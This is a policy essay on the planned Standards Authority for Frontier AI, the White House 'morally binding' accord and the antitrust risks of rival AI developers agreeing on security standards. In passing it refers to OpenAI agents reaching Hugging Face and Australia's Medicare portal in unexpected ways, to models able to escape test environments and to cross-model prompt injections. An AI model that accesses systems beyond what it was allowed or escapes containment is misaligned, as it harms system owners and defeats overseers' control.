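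Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a stronger proposal in July 2026. He wanted an American organisation, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test the most powerful systems before their public release. FINRA is the private body that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis thought industry should provide most of the money, because the organisation would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing power.

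OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

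Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that this plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed creating a public-private regulator. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

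The same account describes four planned jobs for the authority:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a company releases a model
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

Each of these would fill a gap that earlier evidence exposed. A shared definition of an incident, for example, would make Anthropic's review of its test transcripts comparable with OpenAI's. Accreditation could reduce vendors' search for lenient evaluators, which Anderson found in older security testing, but only if the accrediting body were willing to revoke the accreditation of an auditor its own funders liked.

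The working group hadn't agreed on whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre already does some of this work, but some members thought the centre had too few resources for it. The group also hadn't decided how to divide the work between the authority and the centre or how to avoid duplicating it.

They also hadn't decided who would run the authority. Candidates for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Commerce Department's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. These people are well qualified, but METR evaluates the founders' models, and its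 head would be advising a body that accredits evaluators. Conflicts of interest like this are hard to avoid because the field is so small.

The authority's reach was also uncertain. It would write the tests for deciding which models need an evaluation, but Meta and many open-weight developers were unlikely to be in the first round. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and politicians sometimes create a new body to respond to public concern.

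### What FINRA can do

FINRA is private, but federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to be a member. FINRA can demand records from its members, fine or suspend them, and bar individual brokers from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

For example, in 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood, a technology company that runs a popular share-trading app, $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more. The charges included misleading customers and failing to supervise the systems behind several outages, one of which locked customers out during a turbulent week in March 2020. Robinhood could not leave FINRA to avoid the fine and still keep trading.

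| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require membership? | Yes, for nearly all firms that trade with the public | No |
| Who approves its rules? | The SEC | No government body |
| What penalties can it impose? | Fines, suspensions and bans | Not set out |
| Where can a firm appeal? | To the SEC and then the courts | Not set out |
| How many firms does it oversee? | More than 3,000 | Three founders, with other members undecided |

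The number of members matters as well as the legal powers. No brokerage is large enough to dominate FINRA, and FINRA's budget doesn't depend on any one firm's approval. The Standards Authority would supervise the same three companies that set it up and presumably pay for it. If it found a serious fault at one of them, the other two would be judging a direct competitor, knowing that they might be judged next.

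In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA couldn't expel a brokerage, its harshest penalty, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. The same concern about fairness would be stronger for a purely private authority that could keep a company's models off the market.

A private body can still enforce a security standard if its members control something that others need. The big card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, wrote a common security standard for shops and other businesses that handle card numbers. No federal law created it, but businesses follow it because their contracts require it, and one that refuses may have to pay charges or lose the ability to take cards. Concentration let a handful of networks impose one standard on millions of businesses.

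The payment card standard also shows the limits of common security standards. The retailer Target passed an assessment against it in September 2013. Two months later, intruders who had stolen a login from one of Target's refrigeration contractors began collecting the details of about 40 million cards. Passing the assessment had not protected Target from an attack through a supplier with access to its network, and an AI company's connectors create a similar risk.

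Unlike the card networks, which police their customers, the founders of the Standards Authority would mostly have to police themselves, so they would need somebody else to make membership valuable. Insurers could charge uncertified developers more, or government departments could refuse to buy from them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls, arguing that companies already have internal safety systems. This approach addresses the danger of political control but leaves open who would punish a company that largely ignores its own safety system. Critics such as Bill Gates have said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

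### One page and six signatures

Five days after the news about the Standards Authority, six companies signed a different agreement at the White House. Zuckerberg was its chief architect, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and sent round a draft before the companies agreed to it at a lunch on 29 September.

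The one-page accord is known as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The text allows for later legislation but contains no timetable or penalties.

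Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the safety commitments. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. This complicates a common standard, because many businesses use frontier models through those two companies' clouds.

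The deadlines that followed in December made the promises a little more specific. A White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* calls for controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This goal is relevant to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face and to Australia's Medicare portal, but an auditor could not check whether a company had met it. A checkable version might require a company to block all internet access during cybersecurity tests and have a second team confirm the block before each run.

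Nobody outside the companies is responsible for enforcing the accord. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* accurately describes it as a moral obligation, which carries no fine. American consumer law may give the accord slightly more force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about their security, as it often has over broken privacy promises. But the promise has to be specific enough to show that a company broke it. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would risk FTC action, but one that hired an undemanding auditor probably wouldn't.

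Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally prefers voluntary rules to government ones. Zuckerberg was also modest about the accord, telling reporters it was a start that the whole industry could accept.

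The accord may contain so little because so many companies signed it. Getting more companies to sign was easier because they didn't have to agree on what good security looks like. Meta had refused to sign the European code, and Zuckerberg had opposed a new regulator, but he was willing to write an agreement that lets each company set its own standards. He may also have preferred it to a body run by three of Meta's competitors.

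| Developer | Frontier Model Forum, by 2024 | European code of practice | Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Signed | Founder | Signed |
| Google | Member | Signed | Founder | Signed |
| OpenAI | Member | Signed | Founder | Signed |
| Microsoft | Member | Signed | Not a founder | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Member | Signed | Not a founder | Did not sign |
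| Meta | Member | Refused | Not a founder | Signed |
| xAI | Not a member | Signed the safety and security chapter | Not a founder | Signed |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column. Menlo estimated that they received 88 percent of US enterprise spending on model interfaces, so a real standard shared by just those three would reach most large American customers. It would miss most of the activity on OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models lead.

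The European code is the closest thing to a common security standard. Six of the seven developers in the table have accepted its security measures, such as encrypting model weights. Experts wrote the code in a process organised by the European Commission, and a law that carries fines backs it. The purely voluntary efforts haven't yet produced anything as specific.

### May competitors agree on security?

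Competitors must meet and agree to set a common standard, and antitrust law makes them wary of doing so. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that loses business because of such an agreement can sue for three times its losses.

The risk depends on what the companies agree about.

| Subject of the agreement | Example | Antitrust risk | Likely effect on smaller developers |
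|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Warning rivals about a prompt injection that works on several models | Low | Helpful, if they get the warning too |
| Minimum security | Separate credentials for every connector | Moderate | Depends on the cost and on who writes the rule |
| Conditions for release | No launch without an accredited tester's approval | High | Could keep their products off the market |
| Pace | Everyone delays the next generation by six months | Very high | Gives them time to catch up |

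Supporters of an exemption argue that legal uncertainty is harmful even when an agreement would be legal. An attack that works on one company's best model often works on others, so the company that finds it should warn the rest within hours, but its lawyers may need weeks to decide whether that is allowed. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, addresses the argument for giving developers more legal freedom to cooperate on safety.

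Critics can reply that the law already allows much of the cooperation companies need. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. The following year Congress explicitly exempted such exchanges, but the exemption didn't cover fixing prices or dividing up markets.

That reply works well for information about ordinary attacks, such as a list of hostile web addresses, but less well for frontier models. To warn competitors that a new model can escape from a test environment, a developer may have to reveal what an unreleased product can do and roughly when it will be ready. Competition authorities don't want rivals to exchange this kind of commercially sensitive information. An independent body could pass on the warning without the sensitive details, as Ball recommends for information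 that competitors shouldn't exchange directly.

Minimum standards are harder to agree on. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but his objection, as quoted in The Straits Times, is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

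There is a precedent for this fear. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many states copied into law. Makers of steel pipes, who said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. It failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe company sued the largest steel-pipe maker, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel company was not immune from antitrust liability. The steel makers may have been right about the fumes, but the company got into trouble for packing the vote.

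Open-weight developers are in a similar position to the plastic-pipe company. They could not meet a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, because copies would remain on other people's machines. Developers of hosted models could meet it easily. The rule might be justified for some capabilities, but three companies that sell hosted models would gain from it either way, so outsiders could learn very little from their vote for it about whether it was justified.

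The cost of certification can also exclude companies. If certification cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on certification, while one with $50 million would spend 10 percent.

Supporters reasonably respond that small companies and less capable models could be exempt, and SB 53 already does something similar. But a voluntary certificate can become compulsory in practice. If banks and government departments start to ask for it, a small, exempt developer without one still loses the contract.

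An American law from 2004 could reduce this danger. It limits a standards organisation's antitrust damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount, if the organisation notifies the government. To qualify, the organisation has to be open to those affected, balance their interests and offer an appeal. The protection does not cover the companies that take part. A Standards Authority in which three developers made all the decisions would have trouble meeting those conditions. One that also gave votes to customers, security researchers and open-weight developers might qualify without any new exemption, though it would probably take longer to reach agreement.

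Government encouragement does not protect companies from antitrust claims as a law could. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the FTC in 2025, attended the December meeting on the accord's deadlines as a vice chair of the administration's task force, according to Stan. His presence might reassure the companies' lawyers, but in 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that they were immune from price-fixing charges because officials had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. A later administration or a competitor could still challenge an agreement that went beyond security.

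An agreement to slow development would be the most exposed to antitrust challenge. In September Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk supported him. If their companies agreed to release fewer models, they would be restricting supply, and customers could pay more for older products. Gan's model suggests that a common limit on pace could reduce catastrophic risk far more than one company's restraint. That is an argument for having a public authority set the limit, because an antitrust exemption broad enough to let the companies set it themselves could also hide a cartel.

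Cohere scored 8 percent in the evaluation by Stelling and colleagues. The company may object to common rules because it would have to improve most, or criteria designed for catastrophic risks may not suit a company that sells less powerful models to businesses. A standard with less demanding requirements for less capable models would help show which explanation is right, because Cohere could then meet it or explain which requirement was still unreasonable.
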